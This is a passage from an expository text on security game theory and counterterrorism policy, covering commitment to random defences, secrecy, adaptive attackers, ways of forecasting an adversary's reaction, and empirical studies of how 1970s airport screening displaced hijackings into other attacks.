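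Commitment can help when the adversary ranks the targets differently from the defender. Suppose a smuggler earns 50 on route A and 40 on route B, while the defender loses 100 if he uses A and 130 if he uses B. She has a guard who costs nothing and stops 80% of the traffic on whichever route he guards.

- If she commits to keeping him on A, the smuggler moves to B, as before, and she loses 130. If she commits to keeping him on B, the smuggler stays on A and she loses 100, so the guard has achieved nothing.
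- If neither side sees the other's choice, the guard is on A seven times in twelve, which makes the smuggler's expected earnings equal on the two routes. The smuggler uses A 13 times in 23, and she expects to lose 67.8.
- If she commits to keeping the guard on A slightly less than seven times in twelve, A becomes slightly better for the smuggler. He always uses it, and she expects to lose about 53.3.

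The guard's odds are almost the same in the last two cases. The defender gains because she can steer the smuggler towards the route where he does less harm. Without commitment this wouldn't work, because once he was sure to use A, she would want to keep the guard there all the time, and he would expect that and go to B.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove in general that a leader who can commit to a random plan does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game in which both sides choose at the same time, even if the two sides can coordinate through private signals from a third party. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extend the analysis to other games in which a player can blend any two of her plans. The result does not cover a leader who can commit only to a fixed plan. For example, in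 the smuggler game, the leader loses 100 with her best fixed plan, compared with 67.8 if she keeps her choice to herself.

The defender needs the adversary to know and believe the odds that she will protect each target. A government that announces random patrols but sends them to the same place every week has not committed to random patrols.

### Hidden guards catch and announced guards deter

A secret guard on A keeps the defender's loss to 50. If she announces the guard, the adversary gives up with probability *g* and otherwise moves to B. Her expected loss is then 30 + 80(1 − *g*), which is less than 50 only if *g* is more than 3/4.

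She can also announce that there is a guard but hide where he is. With the odds of four in seven, her expected loss is 30 + 54.3(1 − *g*). This is better than also revealing his location, unless the adversary is certain to give up, and better than hiding the guard completely when *g* is above about 0.63.

The figure of 50 assumes that the adversary does not suspect a guard. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, criticise an earlier study of missile deployment for a similar assumption, that secrecy keeps the attacker from knowing the defender's options. Most models assume only that he does not know which option she chose. If he suspects a hidden guard on A, he goes to B, and she loses 110, the same as with a visible guard.

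Whether secrecy helps depends on what else the attacker knows. Zhuang and Bier's model of natural disasters and terrorism implies that openness is always at least as good as secrecy when the attacker knows everything about the defender except her choice. In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) compare telling the truth, misleading the attacker and saying nothing, and find that secrecy or deception can be strictly better than telling the truth when the attacker is unsure what kind of defender he faces.

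Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to an attacker and an attempt costs him 40, so he attacks if his chance of success is above 40%. Half of all sites are strong, where he succeeds 25% of the time, and half are weak, where he succeeds 50% of the time. If no site reveals its strength, his average chance is 37.5% and he attacks none of them. If the strong sites advertise their strength, he knows that the silent ones are weak and attacks those. Weak sites are therefore safer when every site stays silent, and strong sites lose nothing by it.

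Zhuang and colleagues extend the analysis to repeated attacks. Each period, the defender chooses between lasting equipment and short-term measures such as police patrols. If the attacker can see last period's defence before he chooses again, he can tell what kind of defender he faces, so secrecy or deception works for one period at most. It can work for longer if past defences stay hidden. Measures that work even when the attacker knows about them don't have this time limit, so a defender who expects to face the same adversary for years has more reason to rely on them.

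### Attackers who change route halfway

In all these examples the adversary chooses a route once and keeps to it. A hacker who fails to guess a password on an email server can turn to the personnel system instead, and come back to the email server later. Ling, Černý and colleagues (2026), in *Security Games with Layered Defenses*, model such an attacker. Several routes lead to one target, and each has a series of controls that he must break in order. Every attempt at a control takes time and succeeds with a known probability, which usually falls with each failure until the control locks him out. The defender has a fixed total of delay to divide among the controls, because long delays also annoy lawful users. If the attacker reaches the target after time *t*, his reward is

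exp(−λ*t*),

which is 1 for an instant success and close to 0 for a very slow one. The number λ measures his impatience. The defender wants his expected reward to be as small as possible, so the two are purely opposed.

In a small example, the attacker has an 80% chance of breaking the control on one route and, if he fails, a 60% chance on a second attempt. On the other route he gets only one attempt, with a 70% chance of success. If his first attempt fails, he can stay on the first route, which gives him a 92% chance of success overall, or switch, which gives him 94%.

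In larger networks the number of possible plans is enormous, but the attacker's best plan has a simple form. Each route has a score, called a Gittins index, which weighs the reward he can expect from working on it against the time it takes. He can calculate each score without looking at the other routes, and he always works on the route with the highest one. A computer can therefore find his best reply quickly and adjust the delays to counter it.

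Ignoring this kind of switching can make a defender's changes backfire. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026), which allows routes to branch and rejoin, gives an example with a slow door and a gate. An attacker can always break either one, taking 2.5 units of time for the slow door and 1 unit for the gate. Behind the gate are twenty inner doors, each of which allows one attempt that takes 0.1 units and succeeds 10% of the time. With λ = 1, an attacker who commits to one path earns 0.082 from the slow door and 0.033 from the gate. An attacker who can go from one inner door to the next earns 0.177 by starting at the gate.

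Tan and colleagues keep the delays fixed here, but their formula also gives the result of moving delay between the slow door and the gate:

| Division of the delay | Slow door | Gate | Reward if he keeps to one path | Reward if he can switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.082 | 0.177 |
| Best against an attacker who keeps to one path | 2.95 | 0.55 | 0.052 | 0.277 |
| Best against an attacker who can switch | 2.12 | 1.38 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

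A defender who assumes the attacker keeps to one path moves delay from the gate to the slow door and thinks she has cut his reward by more than a third. If he can switch paths, she has raised it by more than half, and she should have moved delay from the slow door to the gate instead. Her change leaves the total delay the same, but the proof that free protection cannot hurt does not apply, because she takes protection away from the gate.

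Ling and colleagues prove that the damage from a wrong assumption of this kind has no upper limit. Their proof concerns a defender who prepares for a *greedy* attacker, who switches routes but looks only one step ahead. He always tries the control he is most likely to break next, allowing for the time it takes. The conference paper states the result, and an earlier version, *How Deep Is Your Defense-in-Depth?* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2025), gives the example behind it. In its example, all routes but one begin with a tempting control and continue with one that nobody can break. The remaining route has a single control, which the attacker breaks half the time.

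The defender can waste a greedy attacker's time by lengthening the tempting controls just enough to keep him interested. With *k* routes, this leaves less than 1/*k* of her total delay for the control on the last route, which is the only one that matters, and an attacker who looks ahead goes straight to it. Suppose there are ten routes and λ times the total delay is 5. If she puts all the delay on the last route, his reward is 0.5 × e^−5, or about 0.003. If she puts less than a tenth of it there, his reward is more than 0.5 × e^−0.5, or about 0.30, which is 90 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the total delay increases.

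Ordinary cases are much milder. Ling and colleagues tested random networks of three, five or eight routes with three controls each. An attacker following the best plan earned between 38% and 83% as much against a defence designed for that plan as against one designed for a greedy attacker. With eight routes and λ = 2, a defender who prepared for a greedy attacker expected him to earn 0.16, but an attacker following the best plan earned 0.70. A defence designed for that plan would have held him to 0.39. These networks are artificial, and the defender has to know the success probabilities, which Ling and colleagues call one of the hardest things to estimate in cybersecurity. In their tests, though, small errors in the probabilities did much less harm than assuming the wrong kind of attacker.

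### Too many routes, slow moves and leaks

Random and joint protection both become less attractive as the number of routes grows. Suppose that there are *n* routes, each with damage of 100, and that a guard reduces the damage to 20 on the route where he stands. If *m* guards move among them at random, the expected damage on every route is

100 − 80*m*/*n*.

Each guard is therefore worth 80/*n*, which is 40 with two routes and 26.7 with three. At a price of 30 per guard, every plan, including full coverage, fails the ordinary cost threshold and is worse than doing nothing once there are three or more routes. Ten guards on ten routes would cost 300 and prevent damage of 80. Hiring by the day does not help, because no route is more dangerous than the others and the defender would have to protect all of them equally.

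Randomness also requires a defence that the defender can move, such as a guard rather than a wall, and even movable defences are often expensive to move. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (2023) studies defenders who keep changing the set-up of a computer system to confuse attackers, with a cost for each change. On the two routes, a guard who goes to A four times in seven changes places on about half of all days. If each move costs more than about 32, the random guard is worse than doing nothing. The defender could move him less often, but then an adversary who saw him yesterday would have a better idea of where he is today.

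If the adversary finds out each morning where the guard is, he takes the other route. With the same odds, the defender's expected loss is

30 + (4/7) × 80 + (3/7) × 100 = 118.6,

which is worse than the 110 she loses with a guard who always stands on A. Random placement beats doing nothing only if the chance that he finds out is below about 46%. A leak does less harm to a plan with two guards, because that plan does not depend on a secret.

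The best random placement of guards is also hard to calculate on a large network. Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023) show in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* that the problem is NP-hard when the adversary always picks his best path. They develop faster approximate methods for an adversary who tends towards better paths but sometimes takes a worse one.

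## How to predict the adversary's reaction

To compare an intervention with doing nothing, the defender needs to predict what the adversary will do in each case. Analysts disagree about how. Some ask experts for the probability of each attack, and others try to infer the adversary's choice from his goals and knowledge. The same security measure at the same price can look better than doing nothing under one forecast and worse under another.

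### Asking experts for probabilities

In 2004 a US presidential directive called for regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security based the first one, in 2006, on probabilistic risk analysis, a method that engineers developed for nuclear reactors. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, objected that terrorists observe the defences and choose their attacks accordingly. It wanted the department to calculate attack probabilities from a model of the terrorists' decisions instead of relying on expert estimates.

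*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defends the department's method. They use the formula that Brown and Cox object to, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. They argue that every probability, whether about terrorists, earthquakes or machines, expresses what somebody believes given what she knows. If the defences change, they think the experts should revise the probabilities.

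Suppose the experts are sure that the adversary uses route A before the guard arrives there. If they keep that forecast, the defender expects to lose 50 with the guard, including his cost. If they instead give the adversary a probability *k* of moving to B, she expects to lose 50 + 60*k*, as before, and the guard is worse than doing nothing if *k* is above 5/6. The formula can therefore predict a reversal only if the experts revise their forecast and get *k* about right.

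Ezell and colleagues also answer the objection that intelligence about terrorists is too vague for numbers. In 1951 US intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". The State Department took this to mean odds well below the 65/35 that Sherman Kent, one of the officials, had in mind. When Kent asked his co-authors what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20, a disagreement that numbers would have exposed.

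Even large disagreements among experts about how the adversary will react do not always matter. If some experts think the adversary will move with probability 0.2 and others say 0.8, the defender's expected loss with the guard is between 62 and 98, which is below the 100 she loses by doing nothing. If the guard costs 40 instead of 30, the range is 72 to 108. That range includes 100, so she has to decide which experts to believe.

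Ezell and colleagues admit that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans because of it. They suggest showing officials the revised risks alongside the original ones. An official considering the guard might then see a total of 50 in one column and 110 in the other, with no way to know which to use.

### What the attacker can find out

Brown and Cox argue that a forecast can change what it forecasts. One attacker they describe avoids whatever the experts rank highest. Another has no idea which attack would work, so he tries the one the experts think most likely to succeed. The experts' ranking then always proves correct, but a random ranking would have done just as well.

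Keeping the forecast secret would prevent this, but Brown and Cox give another example in which secrecy doesn't help. An attacker has the resources for one of two attacks. Attack A succeeds with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so an analyst who knows these figures predicts attack B and protects its target.

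Suppose, however, that the attacker can first research B and learn for certain whether it would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and he attacks B. Otherwise he tries A, which succeeds three times in ten. The expected number of lives saved is then

B protected heavily: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

both protected lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The allocation in this example is poor, but it is not worse than doing nothing. With no protection, 720,000 people would die on average, compared with 180,000 if the defender protects B and 144,000 if she protects both. The defender has misjudged the attacker's plan, but he does not adapt it to the defence, because the defence limits the deaths without changing his chance of success.

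The best plan depends on what he can research:

| What the attacker can learn in advance | Lives saved by protecting B heavily | Lives saved by protecting both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would work | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each would work (he prefers A if both would) | 378,000 | 576,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the plan whose worst result is the least bad. Protecting both targets saves at least 480,000 lives in these cases, while protecting B alone may save only 378,000.

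A supporter of expert judgement could answer that the experts were asked the wrong question. If they think the chance that the attacker can research B is more than 5/8, and otherwise expect him to learn nothing, protecting both is better on average. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn. They are more sceptical about asking experts directly what he will do, and cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that such forecasts are slightly less useful than random guesses.

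Without protection, an attacker who can research both targets kills 720,000 people on average, compared with 600,000 if he can research neither. They also suggest that well-informed attackers may be less of a threat, because he finds 28% of the time that neither attack would work and stays at home, but the attacks he does make always succeed.

The formula also leaves out the attacker's patience. Suppose his chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 each day. If he strikes on the first day when it is at least 0.5, he waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. If he holds out for at least 0.9, he waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. A measure that makes those days half as common doubles his wait but leaves his success rate at 95%.

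### Records that hide a reversal

Brown and Cox do give one example in which protection makes things worse. The defender's records show that attacks of type A succeeded 505 times in 1,100 and attacks of type B 110 times in 1,011. Since A succeeds about four times as often, she protects against A. The attacker knows that some of his people are elite and others are ordinary, which her records do not show:

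| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeed (50%) | 10 of 11 succeed (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeed (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeed (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 succeed (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeed (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with B. B looks harder in the combined figures only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts with B. If the new defence makes everyone switch to B, successful attacks should fall from 615 to about 230 based on the combined records, but rise to about 1,030 based on the separate records for each group.

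The 91% comes from just 11 attacks, but the defence backfires as long as elite attackers succeed with B more than about half the time. It is harder to explain why 1,000 elite attackers chose A when B worked better for them. They need some reason, such as the resources it takes to prepare B, just as the agent in the three-port model needed a reason to head for the strictest port.

### Modelling his decision

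The committee proposed instead representing the attacker's choice as a decision he makes in his own interest. Parnell, Smith and Moxley built a model of this kind for bioterrorism in 2010. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, cite it as an example of a three-move problem, in which the defender prepares, the attacker sees her preparations and strikes, and she then tries to limit the damage.

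Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied several methods to the same example, screening containers for radioactive material. They found it complex to judge directly how likely each attack is and how the defence changes that likelihood. Models of the attacker's decision break this task into smaller judgements. An expert who struggles to estimate how many smugglers the detectors deter may find it easier to judge what smugglers want, what chance of detection they expect and what other routes they have.

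Game theory makes the same move but usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least the odds of each possibility. Rios and Rios Insua call this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides hide what they know. They propose *adversarial risk analysis*, in which the defender models the adversary's decision and turns it into probabilities for her own. It goes as follows:

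1. The defender lists her options, including doing nothing, and writes down her own losses and probabilities.
2. She sets up the adversary's decision as she thinks he sees it, and assumes that he picks what is best for him.
3. Where she is unsure of his aims or beliefs, she writes down a range of values with a probability for each.
4. A computer draws one set of values at random, finds his best choice against each of her options, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which he picks an attack is her probability for that attack.
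5. She uses these probabilities to find the option with the lowest expected loss.

On the two routes, suppose that the adversary gains as much as the defender loses but finds route B troublesome. She thinks that the trouble is worth anything from 0 to 100 to him, all equally likely. Without a guard, he gains 100 on A and at most 80 on B, so he uses A. With the guard, he gains 20 on A and moves only if the trouble is below 60. Her forecast is therefore a 60% chance that he moves, and her expected loss is

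30 + 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 86,

which is better than the 100 she loses by doing nothing.

If she had used only the average trouble of 50, she would have concluded that he was certain to move, because he would gain 30 on B but only 20 on A. She would have expected to lose 110 and predicted a reversal. Her uncertainty about him makes the guard worth buying here. If she thought the trouble was at most 72, the chance that he moves would reach 5/6 and the guard would only break even.

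Uncertainty does not always favour posting the guard. Suppose the defender is fairly confident that the trouble of moving is about 70 for the adversary, so she expects him to stay on A. If she admits that it might be much lower, she must allow for some chance that he moves, which makes the guard look worse.

### How many moves ahead

If the adversary cannot see what the defender has done, he has to guess, and she has to predict his guess. To do that properly, she would have to consider what he thinks she will do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua advise her to continue this reasoning as long as she has information to use. At the level where her information runs out, she gives every possibility the same probability, then checks whether her final choice is sensitive to that assumption.

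They illustrate this with undercover marshals on US flights. On a scale from 0 to 100, the defender scores no marshals and no hijacking at 100, marshals and no hijacking at 80, a hijacking without marshals at 10, and a hijacking with marshals at 0. A hijacking attempt succeeds one time in ten with marshals and eight times in ten without them.

The defender thinks there are two kinds of terrorist. She puts the probability of facing the first kind, who can analyse her decision, at 0.8. She simulates his analysis, treating everything he might think she believes about him as equally likely. She has no idea how the second kind would analyse her decision, but expects him to put the chance of marshals at around 75%. The simulation gives an 84% chance that the first kind attempts a hijacking and a 39% chance that the second does, or 75% overall. Sending marshals then scores 74.0, compared with 45.9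 for doing nothing.

Given these scores, marshals are the better choice if the chance of an attempt is above about 31%. She should send marshals even if every terrorist were of the second kind. But the example cannot produce a reversal, because the terrorists never learn what she chose, so she uses the same 75% whether or not there are marshals.

If the adversary sees the security measure before he chooses what to do, he does not have to guess whether the defender adopted it, and most of the guessing about each other's choices disappears. Some of it returns if she knows things that he does not. Rios and Rios Insua point out that her spending may reveal which sites are vulnerable or important to her. A new guard at a site could therefore draw the adversary's attention to it.

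Much of the recent work stops at two levels of reasoning, in which the defender predicts the attacker's choices but assumes that he does not reason about her strategy. This still takes a lot of computing, because the attacker's problem has to be solved many times for each of her options. Newer algorithms combine the simulation with the search for her best option, and use neural networks to estimate results that have not been computed. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies adversarial risk analysis to a convoy choosing its roads during an urban insurgency, against an opponent of unknown type. The convoy did better with the method in simulated trials, but the simulated opponent was simpler than a real one because he knew all the costs and payoffs.

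### A plot in phases

Ramiah and colleagues use adversarial risk analysis in their 2025 model of plots. An agent planning a bombing must learn to make a bomb, obtain the materials, choose a target and take the bomb there. The police see only indirect signs of which phase he has reached. They can do nothing, gather better information, block a particular task, step in at a particular phase, or make the whole plot impossible.

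Both sides presumably know which phases a bombing requires and in what order. The defender therefore assumes that the adversary has the same picture of the plot as she does. She then has to guess only a limited number of his probabilities, which makes his reaction much easier to predict.

In one example from Ramiah and colleagues, an agent may need to go abroad for training, and the police take his passport on the pretext of an unrelated crime. He gives up if he only follows orders, but if he can improvise, he learns from an accomplice or the internet instead. Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the defender could, by default, assume he chooses between the remaining methods in the same proportions as before.

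They give no numbers for this choice, so the figures below are made up. The last three columns give the forecast for three kinds of agent whose passports the police have taken.

| | Chance that police catch him | Passport not taken | He gives up if he cannot travel | He keeps the old proportions | He picks the method that is hardest to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains abroad | 70% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
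| Learns from an accomplice | 60% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Learns from the internet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Gives up | | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Plots that fail | | 57% | 72% | 44% | 32% |

Taking the passport costs nothing here, but it is better than doing nothing only against the obedient agent. Even then, half of all agents give up but remain free. If the police value that result less than catching the agent, they should take the passport only if they consider the result at least 70% as good.

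The table leaves out some possible advantages of taking the passport. Some improvising agents might still give up, and a bomb-maker who learned from the internet may be less competent. But the agent might also see through the pretext and realise that the police know about the plot. Ramiah and colleagues treat this separately from his discovering the loss of the passport, because an agent who has lost his passport will look for other training, and if he knows that the police are watching he may also hide what he is doing.

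### Worst cases and mistakes

A defender who doesn't trust any forecast of the adversary's aims can prepare for the worst he could do. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) compares this worst-case risk with the risk from an attacker who weighs the disruption he causes against his own effort. The first gives the defender a guarantee, and the second is meant to be closer to the risk from a real attacker.

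Another approach allows the adversary to make mistakes. In a *quantal response* model, he is more likely to choose an attack the more he gains from it, but he does not always choose the best one. If he gains *g*_A on route A and *g*_B on route B, the usual version gives

P(A) = exp(ρ*g*_A) / [exp(ρ*g*_A) + exp(ρ*g*_B)].

When ρ is 0, the attacker picks at random, and as ρ grows he gets closer to always making the best choice. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* uses this kind of formula for both sides, but its attacker formula has a minus sign that would make him favor the site where he gains less. The paper then studies only the defender's mistakes, and proves that she finds the best division of her budget more often as her own ρ rises.

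The table compares these forecasts for the guard on route A at a price of 30. In every row except the third, the adversary gains exactly what the defender loses.

| Forecast | Expected loss from doing nothing | Expected loss with the guard | Effect of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| He keeps to route A | 100 | 50 | 50 better |
| He picks at random | 90 | 80 | 10 better |
| Adversarial risk analysis, trouble of 0 to 100 on route B | 100 | 86 | 14 better |
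| He makes mistakes (ρ = 0.05) | 94.6 | 107.2 | 12.5 worse |
| Worst case | 100 | 110 | 10 worse |

A guard looks more likely to be worse than no guard if we expect the adversary to move elsewhere readily in response, or if we think he was choosing his targets badly before. If he was choosing badly, the defender was losing less than she might have, so she has less to gain from a guard. An adversary who picks at random also chooses badly, but he ignores the guard, so it is still worthwhile.

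The guard does worse against an attacker who makes mistakes than against a perfect one. Without the guard, routes A and B are worth 100 and 80 to the attacker, and he wrongly picks B about 27% of the time. With the guard, they are worth 20 and 80, which makes his choice easier, and he picks the wrong route only 5% of the time. The guard is worthwhile only if ρ is below about 0.013, where he can barely tell a route worth 100 from one worth 80.

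If the adversary makes mistakes, even free protection can backfire. Suppose the defender puts a free guard on B, which reduces the loss from an attack there from 80 to 20 but makes no difference against a perfect adversary. When ρ is 0.05, an adversary facing no guard sometimes attacks B by mistake, and the guard makes him do so less often. The defender's expected loss therefore rises from 94.6 to 98.6. The proof that free protection cannot hurt still holds, because it assumes that the adversary was already choosing well.

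The defender can consider several kinds of adversary and give each a probability. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) allows for opponents who behave randomly as well as ones who reason in various ways. If the defender thinks the adversary is equally likely to be a perfect chooser or a random one, she expects to lose 95 whether or not she puts the guard on A. If she then finds any evidence that the adversary chooses carefully, she should not buy the guard.

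These methods can predict only reactions the analyst has thought of. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists ways attackers may respond to a new defence: switching to another target or tactic, hiding from the defence, avoiding it without changing target, attacking it directly, putting up with it, or reorganising themselves. Leaving out the adversary's best response makes the measure look better than it is. If the defender in the two-route example had forgotten that route B existed, every forecast in the table would have led her to buy the guard.

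## What happened after airports and embassies were protected

Researchers can sometimes check predictions about an adversary's reaction against what adversaries did. In the 1970s, the United States began searching airline passengers for weapons and strengthened security at its embassies. Economists and criminologists have since used records of hijackings, kidnappings and assassinations to work out how attackers responded.

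### The fall in American hijackings

Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 American airliners. Most of the early hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, and from late 1971 some demanded a ransom and a parachute. From January 5, 1973, airlines had to search every passenger and all hand luggage for weapons. Only 11 hijackings took place between then and the end of September 1976.

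Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, asked how many hijackings the new searches had prevented. Using data up to the end of 1972, he estimated how the number of hijackings depended on the chance of arrest, the chance of prison and sentence length. He then forecast that there would have been 52 to 71 hijackings over the next four years if nobody had searched passengers and the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level. That is 41 to 60 more than there were. He attributed a little over half of the difference to the searches before boarding, and the rest to the higher chance of arrest once a hijacking had begun.

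Hijacking may also have been a fad that was ending anyway. Outside the United States there were 174 hijackings from 1968 to 1972 and only 56 over the next four years. Landes added foreign hijackings to his model as a measure of the fad. He estimates that a fad half as strong in the peak years would have meant about 20 fewer American hijackings, and that raising the chance of arrest from its 45% average to 80% would have meant about 70 fewer.

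His model accounts less well for other changes that happened at the same time. In February 1973, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. The share of hijackers heading for Cuba had already fallen from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972. The parachutists had also become discouraged, because only the first of the 18 got away with the money.

The searches cost $194 million in 1974 dollars over the period, after subtracting savings on air marshals and other security staff. That is $3.2 million to $4.7 million for each hijacking prevented, or up to $9.25 million if the agreement with Cuba explains all of the effect that Landes does not credit to searches before boarding. These figures exclude passengers' lost time.

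Landes counted only hijackings, so a terrorist who switched from hijacking to kidnapping diplomats would look the same in his figures as one who gave up terrorism.

### Other kinds of attack

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for this kind of displacement in quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 on transnational terrorism, meaning terrorism that involves people or property from more than one country. They tested six policies, including metal detectors, fortified embassies, two tougher American laws passed in 1984 and the American raid on Libya in 1986.

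Their method combines two techniques. The first, *intervention analysis*, estimates how much a series of numbers shifts when a policy begins. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the number of hijackings each quarter is 4 plus half the previous quarter's number, so it settles at 8. If searches then remove 3 hijackings a quarter, the number drops to 5, then to 3.5, and eventually settles at 2. The long-run effect (−6) is larger than the immediate effect (−3) because each hijacking prevented also reduces the number in later quarters.

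*Vector autoregression* does this for several kinds of attack at once. In its simplest form, the model is

*y*ₜ = *a* + B*y*ₜ₋₁ + *cz*ₜ + random error,

where *y*ₜ lists the number of attacks of each kind in quarter *t*, and *z*ₜ is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards. The table of numbers B allows last quarter's kidnappings, for example, to affect this quarter's hijackings. The list *c* contains a separate effect of the policy on each kind of attack, so a fall in one kind and a rise in another do not cancel out.

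Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased kidnappings, assassinations and *barricade missions*, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. In the long run, stronger embassies led to fewer barricade missions and more assassinations. The tougher laws and the raid on Libya had no noticeable long-run effect on attacks against American interests.

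Enders later described the reaction to metal detectors as one-for-one. According to Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that terrorists switched to other complicated operations, such as kidnappings, and the total number of incidents did not change. Displacement cancelled the gain, and if the new attacks did as much harm as the old ones, the cost of the searches would make the result a reversal.

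The method's weak point is that *z* changes only once for each policy, so the policy's estimated effect includes any other lasting change that began at about the same time. For example, Israel began a series of retaliatory attacks in September 1972, after the killing of its athletes at the Munich Olympics. If these attacks provoked more kidnappings and assassinations, the estimated effect of metal detectors could include some of them.

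### Averaging the studies

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven reasonably rigorous evaluations of policies outside medicine. The seven contain 86 separate estimates. Where possible, Lum and colleagues averaged the estimates for each type of policy, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

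| Policy and outcome | Average change in events per period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Airport searches: hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Airport searches: other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| Airport searches: all outcomes | −1.0 | −2.9 to +1.0 |
| Protection of embassies and diplomats: all outcomes | −0.5 | −2.2 to +1.3 |

The rows are averages over estimates, and each estimate may concern a different kind of attack, so subtracting the first row from the second does not show that searches caused an extra half an attack per period. Suppose hijackings fall by 6 while kidnappings and assassinations each rise by 4. The average rise of 4 is smaller than the fall of 6, yet there are 2 more attacks in total. The error can also go the other way, because some of the studies count attacks that killed or wounded people as a separate outcome, and a single bombing can then be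 counted twice.

Most of the studies draw on the same chronologies of terrorism, so their estimates are not independent. The studies also use different time periods, a month in one and a quarter in most others. Lum and colleagues say their averages are for illustration only. The averages are good evidence that hijackings fell and other attacks rose, but weak evidence about the size of the net change.

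The embassy figure is even harder to interpret because it combines attacks on embassies with bombings and hijackings elsewhere. An average near zero could result from fewer sieges and more assassinations, or from a policy that had no effect.

Officials can rate a security measure more favourably if they judge it by one outcome. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, calls airport screening "Promising" because it reduced hijackings. It also reports the rise in other attacks and warns that the results may not apply to airports today, since most of the data end in 1988.

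### Terrorists and other hijackers

Whether a hijacker moves to another kind of attack presumably depends on why he was hijacking planes. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) separated terrorists from other hijackers in records of 828 hijackings around the world before 1986 and modelled the number of days until the next attempt. In such a model, a policy with coefficient β multiplies the rate of new attempts by exp(β), so the coefficient of −1.598 for flights from American airports means the rate fell by 80%.

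The table converts Dugan and colleagues' coefficients for the measures of early 1973 in the same way. These measures were metal detectors, police at checkpoints and the agreement with Cuba, which came too close together for the researchers to separate their effects.

| Hijackings | Number | Change in the rate of new attempts |
|---|---|---|
| From American airports | 265 | −80% |
| From other airports | 556 | −48% |
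| By terrorists | 123 | −47% (not statistically significant) |
| By others | 700 | −63% |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced ordinary hijackings but not terrorist ones. Their estimate for terrorist hijackings is based on only 123 cases and is compatible with anything from a fall of about 76% to a rise of about 17%, so it doesn't show that the measures failed to reduce them. They acknowledge that the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of hijacking is weak.

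Terrorists carried out only five of the 267 hijackings from American airports. Nearly all of the hijackers Landes studied therefore wanted a trip, money or something else that had little to do with politics. Someone who wanted to hijack a plane to get to Cuba had no obvious reason to assassinate diplomats once airport searches kept him from taking a gun on board. If such hijackers didn't switch to other attacks, the searches simply deterred most of them, and at least some of the extra attacks that Enders and Sandler found came from other people.

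Successful hijackings also encouraged imitation. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier research by Holden, who found that each successful American hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful one for ransom led to two. In their own data, several successes close together were also followed by more attempts. After early 1973, the chance of success for hijackings from American airports fell from 30% to 5%. Preventing successes therefore also discouraged imitators, so in this case adaptation helped the defender.

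Cheaper measures may also change attackers' calculations. After Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, the rate of attempted hijackings from American airports fell by about 39%, with no burden on American passengers.

The fall in hijackings may overstate how many hijackers were deterred, and it did not last. The official records include only hijackers who got past the security gates, so they may omit a man whom guards caught with a gun at a checkpoint. Some of the missing attempts may therefore be arrests, which also help the defender but are not deterrence. Dugan and colleagues count 20 American hijackings in 1980 and 21 in 1983, when the metal detectors were still in place.

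### After September 11

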